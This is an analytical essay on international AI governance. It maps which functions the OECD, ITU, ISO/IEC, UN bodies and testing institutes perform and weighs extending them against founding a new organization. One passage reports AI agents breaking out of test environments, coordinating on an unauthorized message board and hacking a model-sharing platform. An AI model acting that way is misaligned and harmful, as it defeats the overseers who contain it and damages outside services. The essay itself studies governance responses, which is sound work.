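# Which international AI governance functions existing bodies already perform, which none performs, and whether the gaps need a new organization

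## The functions, the bodies, and what counts as a gap

International AI governance covers the rules, technical standards, scientific assessments and institutions through which governments, companies and experts try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. Intergovernmental organizations, standards bodies, expert panels and groups of national agencies each handle part of the work. Their roles often overlap, and none of them is in charge. Scholars of international relations call this arrangement a regime complex. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) concluded in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that AI governance was already one.

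*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons for governments to cooperate. The scientific abilities that make a model useful for drug discovery can also help someone design a dangerous chemical, and a person in one country can use a model from another, so domestic regulation alone may not protect a country's own citizens. A government may also hesitate to regulate its developers while a rival does not regulate its own. And many countries need outside help to benefit from AI because they lack computing power, data and trained people. The paper's eleven authors came mostly from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and universities.

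The dispute over whether this work requires a new international organization predates that paper. *International AI Institutions*, a review of forty-nine proposals for new bodies, recounts that in 2018 France and Canada envisaged an Intergovernmental Panel on AI, modeled on the UN's climate change panel. In 2020 *Fragmentation and the Future*, by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, asked whether a single body or many should govern AI. Calls for new institutions grew as the technology improved. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General formed an advisory body on AI whose terms of reference allowed it to recommend the "functions, form, and timelines for a new international agency", but its final report in 2024 did not call for one. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, expected governments mostly to extend the mandates of existing institutions and to build new ones only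 for some functions. Brookings' *Network Architecture for Global AI Policy* (2025) went further and called consolidation "premature", arguing that diverse, decentralized efforts better suited a fast-moving technology. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) with headquarters in Shanghai. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, interpret the proposal as the start of a second pole in AI governance, open to any state and focused on development, whereas Western-led bodies focus on rights and safety.

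People take three broad positions. Some would extend the existing bodies, some would found a new organization, and the rest would rely on national rules and agreements between a few powerful states. *International AI Institutions* divides the options more finely, for instance by separating the view that existing international law already covers AI from the view that existing institutions must first adapt. Each position assumes something about what the existing bodies do and fail to do, and that can be checked.

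### The bodies already at work

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based organization of mostly wealthy democracies. In 2019, its members adopted a set of AI principles as a recommendation, which carries political weight but is not legally binding. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), now joined with the OECD, also cannot bind its members. It began in 2020, when a group of mostly advanced economies committed to AI development consistent with human rights and shared democratic values.

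The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for telecommunications, and any state can belong. It administers binding rules on the use of radio frequencies, but its AI standards are voluntary unless a national law requires them. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO and IEC) write technical standards together. Their members are national standards organizations, and companies have to follow their standards only when a law, a contract or a large customer requires it.

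The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the evaluation network) links government institutes that test AI models. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its current name in December 2025. It is a club of like-minded governments with no power to issue rules.

In 2025 the UN General Assembly passed one resolution creating both the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose experts assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to every member state. Neither can make binding rules. The most widely adopted AI text is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, approved in November 2021. It is not a treaty, but members must report every four years on how they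 have applied it. Other UN agencies, including the World Health Organization and UNICEF, the children's agency, publish AI guidance in their own fields.

None of these bodies can impose a binding rule on an AI developer. The binding instruments come from Europe. The AI Act is law in the European Union, and in 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organization of European states, opened for signature an AI treaty that can bind only the states that ratify it.

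Guey and colleagues scored fifteen AI governance instruments and institutions, including these bodies, on two scales. Breadth of membership runs from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a universal body. Machinery is scored out of 5, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The evaluation network had the narrowest membership, at 0.25. GPAI and the OECD principles scored 0.5 for breadth and 4 for machinery, while UNESCO's Recommendation and the UN panel and dialogue scored 1 for breadth and 3 for machinery. No universal arrangement in the set scored above 3 for machinery. The scores rest on one team's reading of public documents, and Guey and colleagues had not yet tested whether other coders would reach the same ones, so a one-point difference means little. A trade-off between breadth and machinery is still plausible, because a small group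 of similar governments has less to argue about when it writes a charter.

### Eight functions, and one that was missing

A body's membership and structure do not show what it does. Ho and colleagues instead listed the tasks that international AI governance might require, without assuming who should perform them, and then noted which international efforts were under way for each. They arrived at eight functions, four concerned with research and access to technology and four with rules. The right-hand column below reproduces the row of their table that names existing efforts.

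| Function | What it involves | Existing international efforts, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct or support AI safety research | Developing ways to reduce misuse and accidents, including tests of what models can do | None |
| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Reaching a shared international understanding of what advanced AI may bring | OECD, GPAI, G7, ITU |
| Develop frontier AI | Building the most capable systems | None |
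| Distribute and enable access to AI | Opening such systems to more countries, with the education and infrastructure to use them | None |
| Set safety norms and standards | Writing guidelines for how developers build and release AI and how states regulate it | ISO/IEC |
| Support implementation of standards | Helping others apply the guidelines | None |
| Monitor compliance | Auditing, evaluating, certifying or licensing to make sure that parties keep to standards and agreements | None |
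| Control AI inputs | Managing or monitoring models, computing power, data and other ingredients | Semiconductor export controls |

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 through its Hiroshima Process.

In their text, Ho and colleagues acknowledged slightly more existing work than the table shows. They mentioned a British taskforce and a proposed American research institute that might grow into joint safety research, though both were still exploratory. On rules, they saw early standards from ISO and IEC but "little in the way of implementation support, oversight or certification".

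Their table also matches each function with the purposes it could serve. For managing the risks that come from rivalry between states, they gave a firm yes only to monitoring compliance and controlling inputs. There was no international effort to monitor compliance, and the only international efforts to control inputs were export controls. International activity in 2023 centered on discussion, with the least activity on the tasks that rival states would need from each other.

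But a cell can be empty for more than one reason. Nobody can monitor compliance with an agreement that does not exist, and Ho and colleagues wrote of compliance with a *future* governance regime. The row is also three years old and predates the evaluation network, the UN panel and the UN dialogue, so the full cells should be rechecked, as should the empty ones for safety research and help with standards.

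The eight functions omit emergency coordination, which means alerting other states to a serious AI incident, assessing it together and aligning the response. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN AI Advisory Body's interim report of December 2023, proposed seven functions, the sixth of which was to monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency response. The advisory body was concerned about AI tools that lower the barrier to weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, and the possibility of AI that escapes human control. It cited the International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Health Organization's disease surveillance as models for how states might report to one another.

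The advisory body then broke its functions into fifteen smaller tasks and estimated how long each would take to set up. It gave scientific assessment six to twelve months and standard-setting twelve to twenty-four. Its longest estimate, more than thirty-six months, was for enforcement, emergency response, and monitoring and verification. Counted from December 2023, that placed all three beyond December 2026. The figures are judgments by a panel of experts, who drew on existing research and on an analysis of the gaps in nine initiatives. The nine included Chinese and American national measures, a private partnership, the OECD principles and the G7 process. Even so, the ordering matches the empty cells in the other table. *International AI Institutions* likewise treats stabilization and emergency response as one of its seven separate models. Adding emergency coordination to the eight functions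 gives nine.

### What later maps found

The *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (May 2024) is the UN's study of its own system. A working group of more than forty UN entities, co-led by the ITU and UNESCO, prepared it for the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination. The group surveyed the UN system, received answers from 44 entities, interviewed ten of them, and reviewed the existing literature. Respondents identified more than fifty laws and instruments that apply to AI directly or to related matters such as data, cybersecurity and copyright.

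That number shows how far the UN's remit reaches but very little about what the UN does to govern AI. The working group said it had not assessed the instruments' quality or compared them with instruments outside the UN. The instruments range from UNESCO's Recommendation, which is about AI, to the convention on civil aviation, which applies to AI only where an aircraft or an air traffic system uses it. The agencies that filled in the survey also had an interest in appearing active.

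The group's concessions therefore carry more weight. It observed gaps in four broad functions: scientific consensus; norm-setting; regulatory coordination, monitoring and enforcement; and help for developing countries. It also found no internationally coordinated way for people to seek redress for harm from AI, apart from voluntary efforts to record incidents. Ho and colleagues had listed active bodies for two of the four functions, consensus and norm-setting, a year earlier. The two accounts are compatible, since a body can work on a task and still leave much of it undone, but a table with only full and empty cells can't show that.

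The largest map is an academic study, *The Emerging Regime Complex for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for which Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg sorted more than a hundred institutions into fixed categories so that they could count patterns across the whole set. Geith's conference paper, *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, sets out an approach of this kind. It describes a regime complex by its scale (how many bodies there are), diversity (how much they differ), density (how closely they crowd together) and hierarchy (whether any outranks the others). Its data run from 2015 to 2024.

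Guey and colleagues summarize the 2025 study as finding that the field has no hierarchy, clusters in Europe, and shows only weak differentiation by function. The weak differentiation matters most for identifying gaps. Many AI governance bodies do similar things, rather than dividing up tasks such as assessing the science, writing standards, and checking compliance. A hundred institutions can therefore leave a task undone, so the number of institutions does not show how well they cover the work.

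Weak differentiation alone does not show that any function is unperformed, because a hundred bodies could cover every function thinly. Nor does it settle whether a new organization is needed. Someone who favors consolidation will see duplicated effort, but Cihon, Maas and Kemp, whose 2020 article Guey and colleagues review, concluded that fragmentation has benefits as well as costs, since competing forums can experiment and adapt. Guey and colleagues also point out that their map's coverage ends before the newest bodies appeared. Geith's *The AI governance regime complex* (2026) has since compared the AI field with other transnational policy issues.

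### Five tests

None of these maps shows how well a body does its task, and the dispute over a new organization depends on that. Each body's performance can be graded on five tests: mandate, coverage, access, capacity and effect.

A body's mandate is what its founding document or its members authorize it to do. The wording of a mandate matters. For example, the ITU has an elected board that monitors compliance with the radio regulations and considers reports of interference that states have failed to resolve. The ITU also writes AI standards, but the board has no authority over them.

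A body's coverage depends on whether the states that host the leading AI developers, above all the United States and China, take part, not on how many members it has.

Access is whether the body can see what it has to judge, such as a model before release, a developer's test results or the records of an incident. Ho and colleagues thought even a well-funded international safety project might struggle to get enough access to the models, which belong to companies.

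Capacity means the staff, money, computing power and expertise that the task requires. The UN working group advised the UN system to build more AI expertise of its own.

A body has effect if governments or developers act differently because of its work. Legal force helps but is not essential. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits states against its safety standards and cannot enforce them, but US authorities can bar the flights of a country that fails to meet them. Effect is the hardest test to apply because a company may adopt a standard that it would have followed anyway.

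A function counts as performed when at least one international body passes all five tests for it. It counts as partly performed when a body has the mandate and does the work but fails at least one of the other tests. It counts as not performed when no international body has the mandate, or when the body that has it does not act on it. A gap is any function that is partly performed or not performed.

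The tests apply to each body separately, so one body's strengths do not make up for another's weaknesses. Suppose that a universal organization has both the United States and China as members but never examines a model, while a small club of testing institutes examines models but excludes China. Together they pass every test, but they still perform the function only partly unless the club shares its results with the organization and the organization can act on them.

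### A worked case: control of AI inputs

The cell for control of inputs was full in 2023, so it is a good one to try the tests on. The inputs to an AI system are models, data and, above all, computing power, which comes from specialized chips. Only a few companies and countries design and manufacture those chips, so a handful of governments can restrict the supply to everyone else. They do this by requiring exporters to get a license from their own government before selling a listed product abroad, and the government can refuse.

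Ho and colleagues described how the United States, Japan and the Netherlands used export controls to stop the sale of certain AI chips and chip-making equipment to China.

These are strong measures, but no international body passes even the first test, because none has a mandate from its members to decide who may buy AI chips. The authority comes from each government's own export law. Coverage fails too, because China is the target of the controls and has no part in making them. License applications go to national officials, so any information in them about who is buying computing power stays with the government that collects it unless that government chooses to share it. The expertise is in the same national offices. The controls may well change what Chinese developers can build, but that would be an effect of American, Japanese and Dutch policy, and each government can loosen or tighten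 its rules on its own.

The grade is "not performed", although the cell in the 2023 table was full. *International AI Institutions* groups export controls with unilateral regulation, in which a state acts alone and relies on the effects abroad. That classification fits better than treating the controls as performing the function, even though three governments with similar rules restrict the supply of chips well beyond their own borders. The controls are also narrower than the function, which Ho and colleagues meant to cover models and data as well as chips. Their aims were to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading and to make an agreement between states easier to monitor. Export controls against one country partly serve the first aim but do little for the second, since no such agreement exists.

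This does not mean that an international body should take on input control. Ho and colleagues suggested that governments might explore it in the longer term if cheaper computing put dangerous systems within reach of many people, but they warned of significant trade-offs because the same chips and models have many harmless uses.

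## The case for extending existing bodies

No international body controls AI inputs. Supporters of the existing bodies think governments should fill gaps like this by giving the missing tasks to organizations that already have members, staff and a budget, instead of founding a new one. They would also have governments connect these organizations so that each can use the others' work. *International AI Institutions* calls this approach "decentralized but coordinated".

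Supporters of extending existing bodies begin with how much governments have already built. Brookings traces one example to 2016, when Japan proposed that the G7's digital ministers study networked AI. The G7 handed the project to the OECD, whose members turned it into the AI principles of 2019, and the G20, a larger group that includes China, drew on those principles for its own declaration. In 2023 Japan started the Hiroshima Process, which led to the G7's code of conduct. Forty-nine governments outside the G7 then formed a group to support the code, and the OECD built a system through which companies report how they apply it. The G7 did start one new body, GPAI, which in 2024 pooled its members and experts with the OECD's.

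Governments can pass a task from a small forum to a larger one without a founding treaty. This arrangement is fragile because every text involved is voluntary and political interest can lapse. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the G7 leaders who met at Évian in June 2026 left the Hiroshima Process out of their texts.

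A new treaty organization would start work much later than existing bodies could. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) examine past trade and environmental agreements in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, nineteen countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 percent. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38 percent cut. Talks over a new technology go especially slowly when a few states hold most of the stake in it and companies know more about it than governments do, and both are true of AI.

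China's proposed organization, WAICO, is a partial counterexample, because it shows that a new body can form quickly if its founders do not wait for the states that disagree. Within a year of its announcement, twenty-nine countries had signed an agreement to establish it. But none of them was Western, according to participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarized, and few were African.

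A new organization would also compete with the OECD, the ITU and other existing bodies for scarce machine-learning specialists and diplomats' time. Cihon and colleagues warned that centralizing could draw discussion away from bodies with experience of the subject. An extra venue also makes it easier for powerful states to choose one that favors them. When the UN's trade and development conference took up intellectual property, developed countries pushed the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the World Trade Organization (WTO), over the protests of developing countries.

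The objection that a new body would duplicate work also applies to the present arrangement. Several secretariats hire the same kinds of experts, and meetings are scattered around the world, which is hardest on poorer states and civil-society groups. A single body would reduce these costs only if the others handed over their AI work; otherwise it would add to them.

Several forums can also try different approaches at once. Brookings calls the results "natural experiments" and expects some efforts to do better than anyone hoped, others to survive and some to fail. One failure need not stop the rest, whereas the collapse of a flagship agency might discredit better proposals that came after it. Brookings cites the internet as a precedent. No central body governs it, and companies, engineers and other users take part in a loose set of organizations that maintain the protocols that keep traffic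 moving. Brookings admits that the internet is also a warning, since its networks spread harmful information and engineers had to add security later.

Existing bodies specialize so little, however, that many forums are probably repeating the same few experiments. Dozens of groups have written AI principles, but none has tried inspecting a developer under an international agreement, so nobody is learning how to do it.

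The last step in the argument is Brookings's conclusion that only networked governance can keep up with AI. Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, governments had started the Hiroshima Process, obtained voluntary commitments from the leading American developers, and signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a summit in Britain. Formal organizations do adapt slowly. Cihon and colleagues cite the International Labour Organization, which struggled in the 1990s to reform its own rules on participation and rulemaking. But they also think founders can make an organization less brittle by giving it expiry dates, regular renegotiation or a structure that grows in modules. And the quick results of 2023 were all voluntary, so they are weak evidence of how fast a network could agree on inspections.

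### What a central body would add

Cihon and colleagues do not endorse the network. Their strongest argument for centralizing is political power. Trade has a central organization, the WTO, and negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental policy has no equivalent, and its separate treaties have worked against each other. From 1987, for example, the Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to protect the ozone layer by switching to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took nearly three decades to amend the protocol.

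International bodies with stricter rules tend to attract fewer members. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change limited its legal obligations so that the US president could join without a Senate vote. A central AI body would face the same choice between strict rules and wide participation, and the states that lead in AI have the most reason to stay out of a strict body. Several smaller agreements might let them accept some commitments and decline others.

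Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be better than fragmentation, but that locking in a bad design could be worse. Until governments can tell which outcome to expect, the researchers recommend monitoring whether existing bodies contradict each other, coordinate, and fill gaps without prompting. They suggest that the OECD's AI policy observatory or the UN Chief Executives Board could review the results regularly. The Board's 2024 white paper did part of this, but only for the UN's own system.

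### The advisory body's verdict on an agency

The most official statement of the case for extension is the final report of the UN AI Advisory Body, from September 2024. The body's members served in a personal capacity, and the report represents a majority view. They recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a technical standards exchange, a skills-building network, a global fund, a framework for training data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to connect them. They did not "currently recommend" establishing a new agency.

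They gave political reasons first. After consultations around the world, they judged that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organization. They also limited themselves to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

Their other reasons concern the agencies that people usually propose as models. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) deals with specific materials, many under government control, and with weapons that are expensive to build and hard to hide. The UN AI Advisory Body expected AI weapons to be neither expensive nor hard to hide. The UN's aviation and shipping agencies can separate civilian uses from military ones, which regulators of general-purpose AI cannot easily do. These are good reasons not to copy the IAEA but weaker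 reasons to reject an agency of some other design, which the report allows for.

Members of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI thought that if AI risks became more serious and more concentrated, states might need an institution with the powers the members had declined to recommend. The possible triggers they named were the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, the release of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence, which they did not see in the systems of 2024. Among other tasks, such an agency might verify compliance with international obligations, investigate incidents and coordinate emergency responses. The interim report had estimated how long such tasks would take, but the final report's section on an agency sets conditions without giving a date.

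The report therefore supports extension less strongly than it first appears to. The advisory body postponed the tasks of verifying compliance and running an emergency response, and never found that existing organizations could do either. It also warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge. To reduce that danger, it wanted distinguished experts to keep watch and the scientific panel to commission research on when an agency might become necessary.

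### What the General Assembly created

In September 2024, UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to set up a panel and a dialogue. They did not adopt the advisory body's proposal for a fund under the UN Secretariat or, as Brookings notes, its proposal for a UN body to coordinate standards. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) created the panel and the dialogue in a reduced form.

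| | UN AI Advisory Body, 2024 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | An annual report, quarterly digests, and extra reports when new risks emerge | One annual summary report, with thematic briefs if the panel wants them |
| Policy dialogue | Twice a year, with voluntary sharing of serious AI incidents | Once a year for up to two days; incidents are not among the listed topics |
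| Support | A new AI office reporting to the Secretary-General | Help from existing UN entities, within existing resources |
| Watch for signs that an agency is needed | Research by the panel | Nobody has the task |

The bottom row matters most for the argument. The advisory body could with some confidence recommend postponing a new agency because it expected someone to monitor whether one had become necessary. The Assembly accepted the postponement without assigning anyone to do that monitoring. The panel may still raise the subject in its assessments, but its mandate limits it to reports that do not prescribe policy.

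The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, chaired by Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. Participation was wide, with delegations from 163 countries as well as companies, academics and civil-society groups, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. But the meeting took place more than twenty-one months after governments agreed to hold it. That is slow for a forum with no powers, and it weakens the case that working through the UN saves time.

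The Secretary-General, António Guterres, listed safety, human rights, help for developing countries and transparency as his priorities, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the opening. He asked for common minimum requirements for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He also proposed a child safety pledge under which companies would test any AI system that children can use and submit to independent oversight.

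The United States took part at the working level. Katie Strickland, an adviser at the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty, according to Tanner and colleagues. Roberto Viola of the European Commission, speaking for the European Union, emphasized independent evidence. The text of his statement, the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), also refers to recent developments in frontier AI that showed the importance of "timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness". Information-sharing and preparedness are both part of emergency coordination, but the statement proposed no arrangement for either.

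In the consultations before the meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank building capacity first. Most other groups put safety first. In *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international-law blog EJIL: Talk!, Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew and two colleagues compared the national statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay tied AI to international human rights law, while the joint statement of China and the Group of 77, a large coalition of developing countries, did not mention human rights. Ayalew and his colleagues found that governments agreed most on access to AI, and very little on which forum should keep AI from endangering peace or security.

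The Dialogue's two Co-Chairs wrote an eighteen-page summary, released on 8 September. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's technology office (ODET), sets out the four areas of emerging convergence they observed, none of which concerns checking compliance or responding to an accident. The four are that AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity; that divides in computing power, data and skills persist; that developers and governments must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, at every stage; and that nobody can govern AI alone.

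The Dialogue could not have decided anything on those subjects either. The resolution makes it a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice. Military AI is outside its remit, so Guterres could call for a ban on autonomous weapons only as an aside at the opening. On the five tests, it has a mandate for discussion and the widest coverage of any AI forum, but no access to models or incident records and no budget of its own. It is too new for anyone to judge its effect.

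Supporters of the network see these limits as part of the design. Ayalew and his colleagues describe the Dialogue as a space that connects other forums, where governments can compare their rules and, where appropriate, make them compatible. One participant in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarized compared the UN to an orchestra conductor. Joris de Mooij is more cautious in the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), arguing that including every country gives the forum its legitimacy but makes it hard to get past the lowest common denominator. The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will test whether it can, because its Co-Chairs must seek common understandings among governments on the priorities for AI governance.

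### Where would the authority come from?

Closer links between the OECD, the ITU, the evaluation network and the UN Dialogue would speed up the exchange of information, but they would not give these bodies new powers. None of them can order a developer to open a model to inspectors or oblige a state to report an accident. The UN already runs a similar forum for the internet, the Internet Governance Forum, which discusses subjects from across the field. But as Cihon and colleagues point out, it has no mandate even to consolidate principles, let alone to negotiate agreements.

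Supporters of extension have two replies. The first is that a new agency would begin with the same problem. International bodies have only the powers their members grant, and a government that refuses to let an existing organization inspect its developers is unlikely to let a new one do so. Cihon and colleagues also considered the possibility that, if the obstacle is rivalry between states, a central body may only add complexity. American policy fits that description. The Trump administration opposes letting international bodies create AI governance frameworks at all, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The reply is a good one, but it supports widening existing mandates, which requires new consent from members. It does not show that linking bodies under their present mandates would be enough.

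The other reply is that enforcement can stay with the members, as it does in aviation. The UN AI Advisory Body also gives the example of finance. In 1989 the G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force to combat money laundering. The task force has no treaty, but its members review one another against common recommendations, and countries and companies that fall short damage their reputations. It later extended its work to the financing of terrorism.

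This precedent counters the claim that only a treaty organization can change what states do. It is weaker support for avoiding a new organization, because the task force was itself a new body, as was the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 to warn of risks to the financial system. The task force also had recommendations to check countries against, but governments have not agreed on comparable rules for frontier AI.

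The case for extension is strongest where a body already has a mandate and needs money, members or better connections. For verification and emergency coordination, it depends on whether governments grant authority they have so far withheld, and whether an existing charter would allow a body to exercise it. The UN General Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens in September 2027, and may decide whether the Dialogue and the panel continue, and on what terms.

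## The case for a new international organization

Advocates of a new organization focus on verification and emergency coordination, the two tasks for which the case for extending existing bodies is weakest. Their strongest argument is that a body can do this work only if it has governments' consent by treaty, technical staff, secure handling of secrets, and a duty to act, and no existing body has all four.

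Governments' consent comes first because most of the evidence belongs to companies. An inspector needs a legal right to see a model, its test results or the computers that trained it, and normally only the company's home government can create that right. A voluntary pledge is a poor basis because a government can drop it when an inspection becomes awkward. A treaty also binds later governments unless they formally withdraw, and it can require its members to pass the domestic laws that let inspectors in. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* argues for accepting such obligations because deliberate misuse of powerful AI, or loss of control over it, can harm people across borders, so governments may be unable to keep their own citizens safe without help from others.

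The inspectors must understand what they see, so some of them must be able to test a frontier model themselves instead of relying on the developer's summary. They must also keep what they see secret. Anyone with enough hardware can run a model if they have its weights, the numbers that training produces, so a theft from the inspectors could spread the capability that governments wanted to contain. The duty to act matters most in an emergency, when the state where an accident happened has a strong incentive to ask officials to wait a few more days. Officials who are allowed but not required to raise the alarm will find that request hard to refuse.

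The ITU is based on a treaty but does not inspect frontier models. The evaluation network's institutes test models, but the network has no treaty and China is not a member. On paper, the UN Security Council comes closest to filling the gap, because the UN Charter makes it responsible for international peace and lets it bind every member state. But it has no AI inspectors, and any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a decision.

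The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons combines all four. It sends its inspectors into private chemical plants under a treaty that also protects business secrets. One member can demand an inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organization's executive council vote to stop it. But governments had agreed on what to ban before they created the organization, and they have not agreed on what to ban in AI.

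The list of four also doesn't prove that the body must be new. Members could add a treaty, a laboratory and secure rooms to an organization they already have. An advocate of a new organization can answer that this amounts to founding a second organization inside the first and inheriting the first one's voting rules and budget disputes. How strong that answer is depends on the existing organization's charter.

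### What the proposals would assign to a new body

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Erdélyi and Goldsmith made an early and influential proposal for an International Artificial Intelligence Organization. It would give governments a forum and set international standards, with the aim of a unified framework that could inform national policies. The UN Dialogue now provides a forum, and ISO and IEC write standards, although nobody has unified the rules. These functions alone are therefore a weaker reason to found an organization today than they were in 2018.

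Ho and colleagues went further with the Advanced AI Governance Organization, one of four institutions they outlined in 2023. It would set standards for managing global threats from advanced models, help others apply them and possibly monitor compliance. The other three would build scientific consensus, widen access to frontier AI and conduct safety research. Governments have since given the consensus work to the UN panel, but they have not created a body to monitor compliance, a function Ho and colleagues treated as optional.

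In *The Potential Functions of an International Institution for AI Safety*, Leone de Castris and Thomas (2024) compared the national safety institutes that Britain and the United States had recently set up with international bodies in neighboring policy areas. They grouped what an international AI safety institute could do into technical research and cooperation, safeguards and evaluations, and support for policymaking. They thought the OECD, G7 and UNESCO frameworks fell short because governments still lacked a standing international process for finding and assessing dangerous capabilities, but wrote that a new body was not the only option. The evaluation network has since taken up some of the technical work on a smaller scale.

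As existing bodies have taken on more of the discussion, standard-setting and research, the case for a new organization has narrowed to the functions that governments find hardest to hand over.

### The leaders' call

The idea reached heads of government in September 2026, after a summer of incidents. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's autonomous agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September. Four years earlier, only five delegations had raised it. One candidate to succeed António Guterres as Secretary-General had already called for AI regulation akin to that for nuclear weapons, according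 to the headline of AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, gathered support for a joint statement partly by text message. He told Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), for *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed within ten minutes. The office of Finland's president posted the statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on 21 September with the names of leaders and ministers from twenty countries and of the president of the European Commission. The Dutch government published it the next day, and Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*. The countries include Germany, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, so the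 initiative was not only European.

The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments and regional organizations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They asked UN members to build on existing mechanisms and to "explore creating an international institution" able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that governments regard as a reason to act.

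This is the most prominent official support so far for a new body, but the signatories committed only to exploring one, and they put existing mechanisms first. "Enable verification" could mean an inspectorate, or only an agreed method that national institutes apply. The signatories named no thresholds. For emergencies, they left incident reports to governments and regional organizations and gave the institution the job of calling states together. Unless the institution also receives the reports, it would not know when to call them together.

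### What the Security Council heard

As president of the Security Council, France convened a briefing on frontier AI on 23 September. According to the Center on International Cooperation, this was the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems. France argued that the subject falls within the Council's responsibility for peace because AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

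The speakers included Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, and the heads of two leading developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The table lists their requests alongside those of Guterres and the 21-country statement. It draws on the published text of *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* and on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

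| | Standards and testing | Verification or oversight | Incidents | New body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21-country statement | Common standards; mandatory testing before release | An institution able to enable verification | Shared reports of serious incidents | To be explored |
| Bengio | Licenses for frontier AI; compulsory liability insurance | Developers prove safety to independent experts; international agreements | A common definition and a shared reporting mechanism | None named |
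| Altman | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks | None reported | Fast reporting and classification; secure channels for sharing threats | None reported |
| Amodei | Common global tests for misuse and loss of control | Systems that let states assess models and verify commitments | Notification of incidents that matter to global security | None reported |
| Guterres | Independent ways to evaluate powerful systems | Independent, credible oversight | Openness about serious incidents and near misses | None named |

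Everyone in the table wanted some form of incident reporting, but only the 21-country group raised the possibility of a new institution. Of the three speakers at the Council, Amodei asked for the functions closest to those of an inspectorate. He also wanted governments to begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, starting with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban, which Stanciuc (2026) singled out in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons*, would give inspectors a rule to check.

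Bengio's licensing proposal does not need a world regulator, since national authorities already license medicines, aircraft and power stations. It would need some international assurance that one country's licensing is as strict as another's. Bengio also rejected the companies' explanation that a race forces them to keep going, and told the Council that the companies could slow down if they chose.

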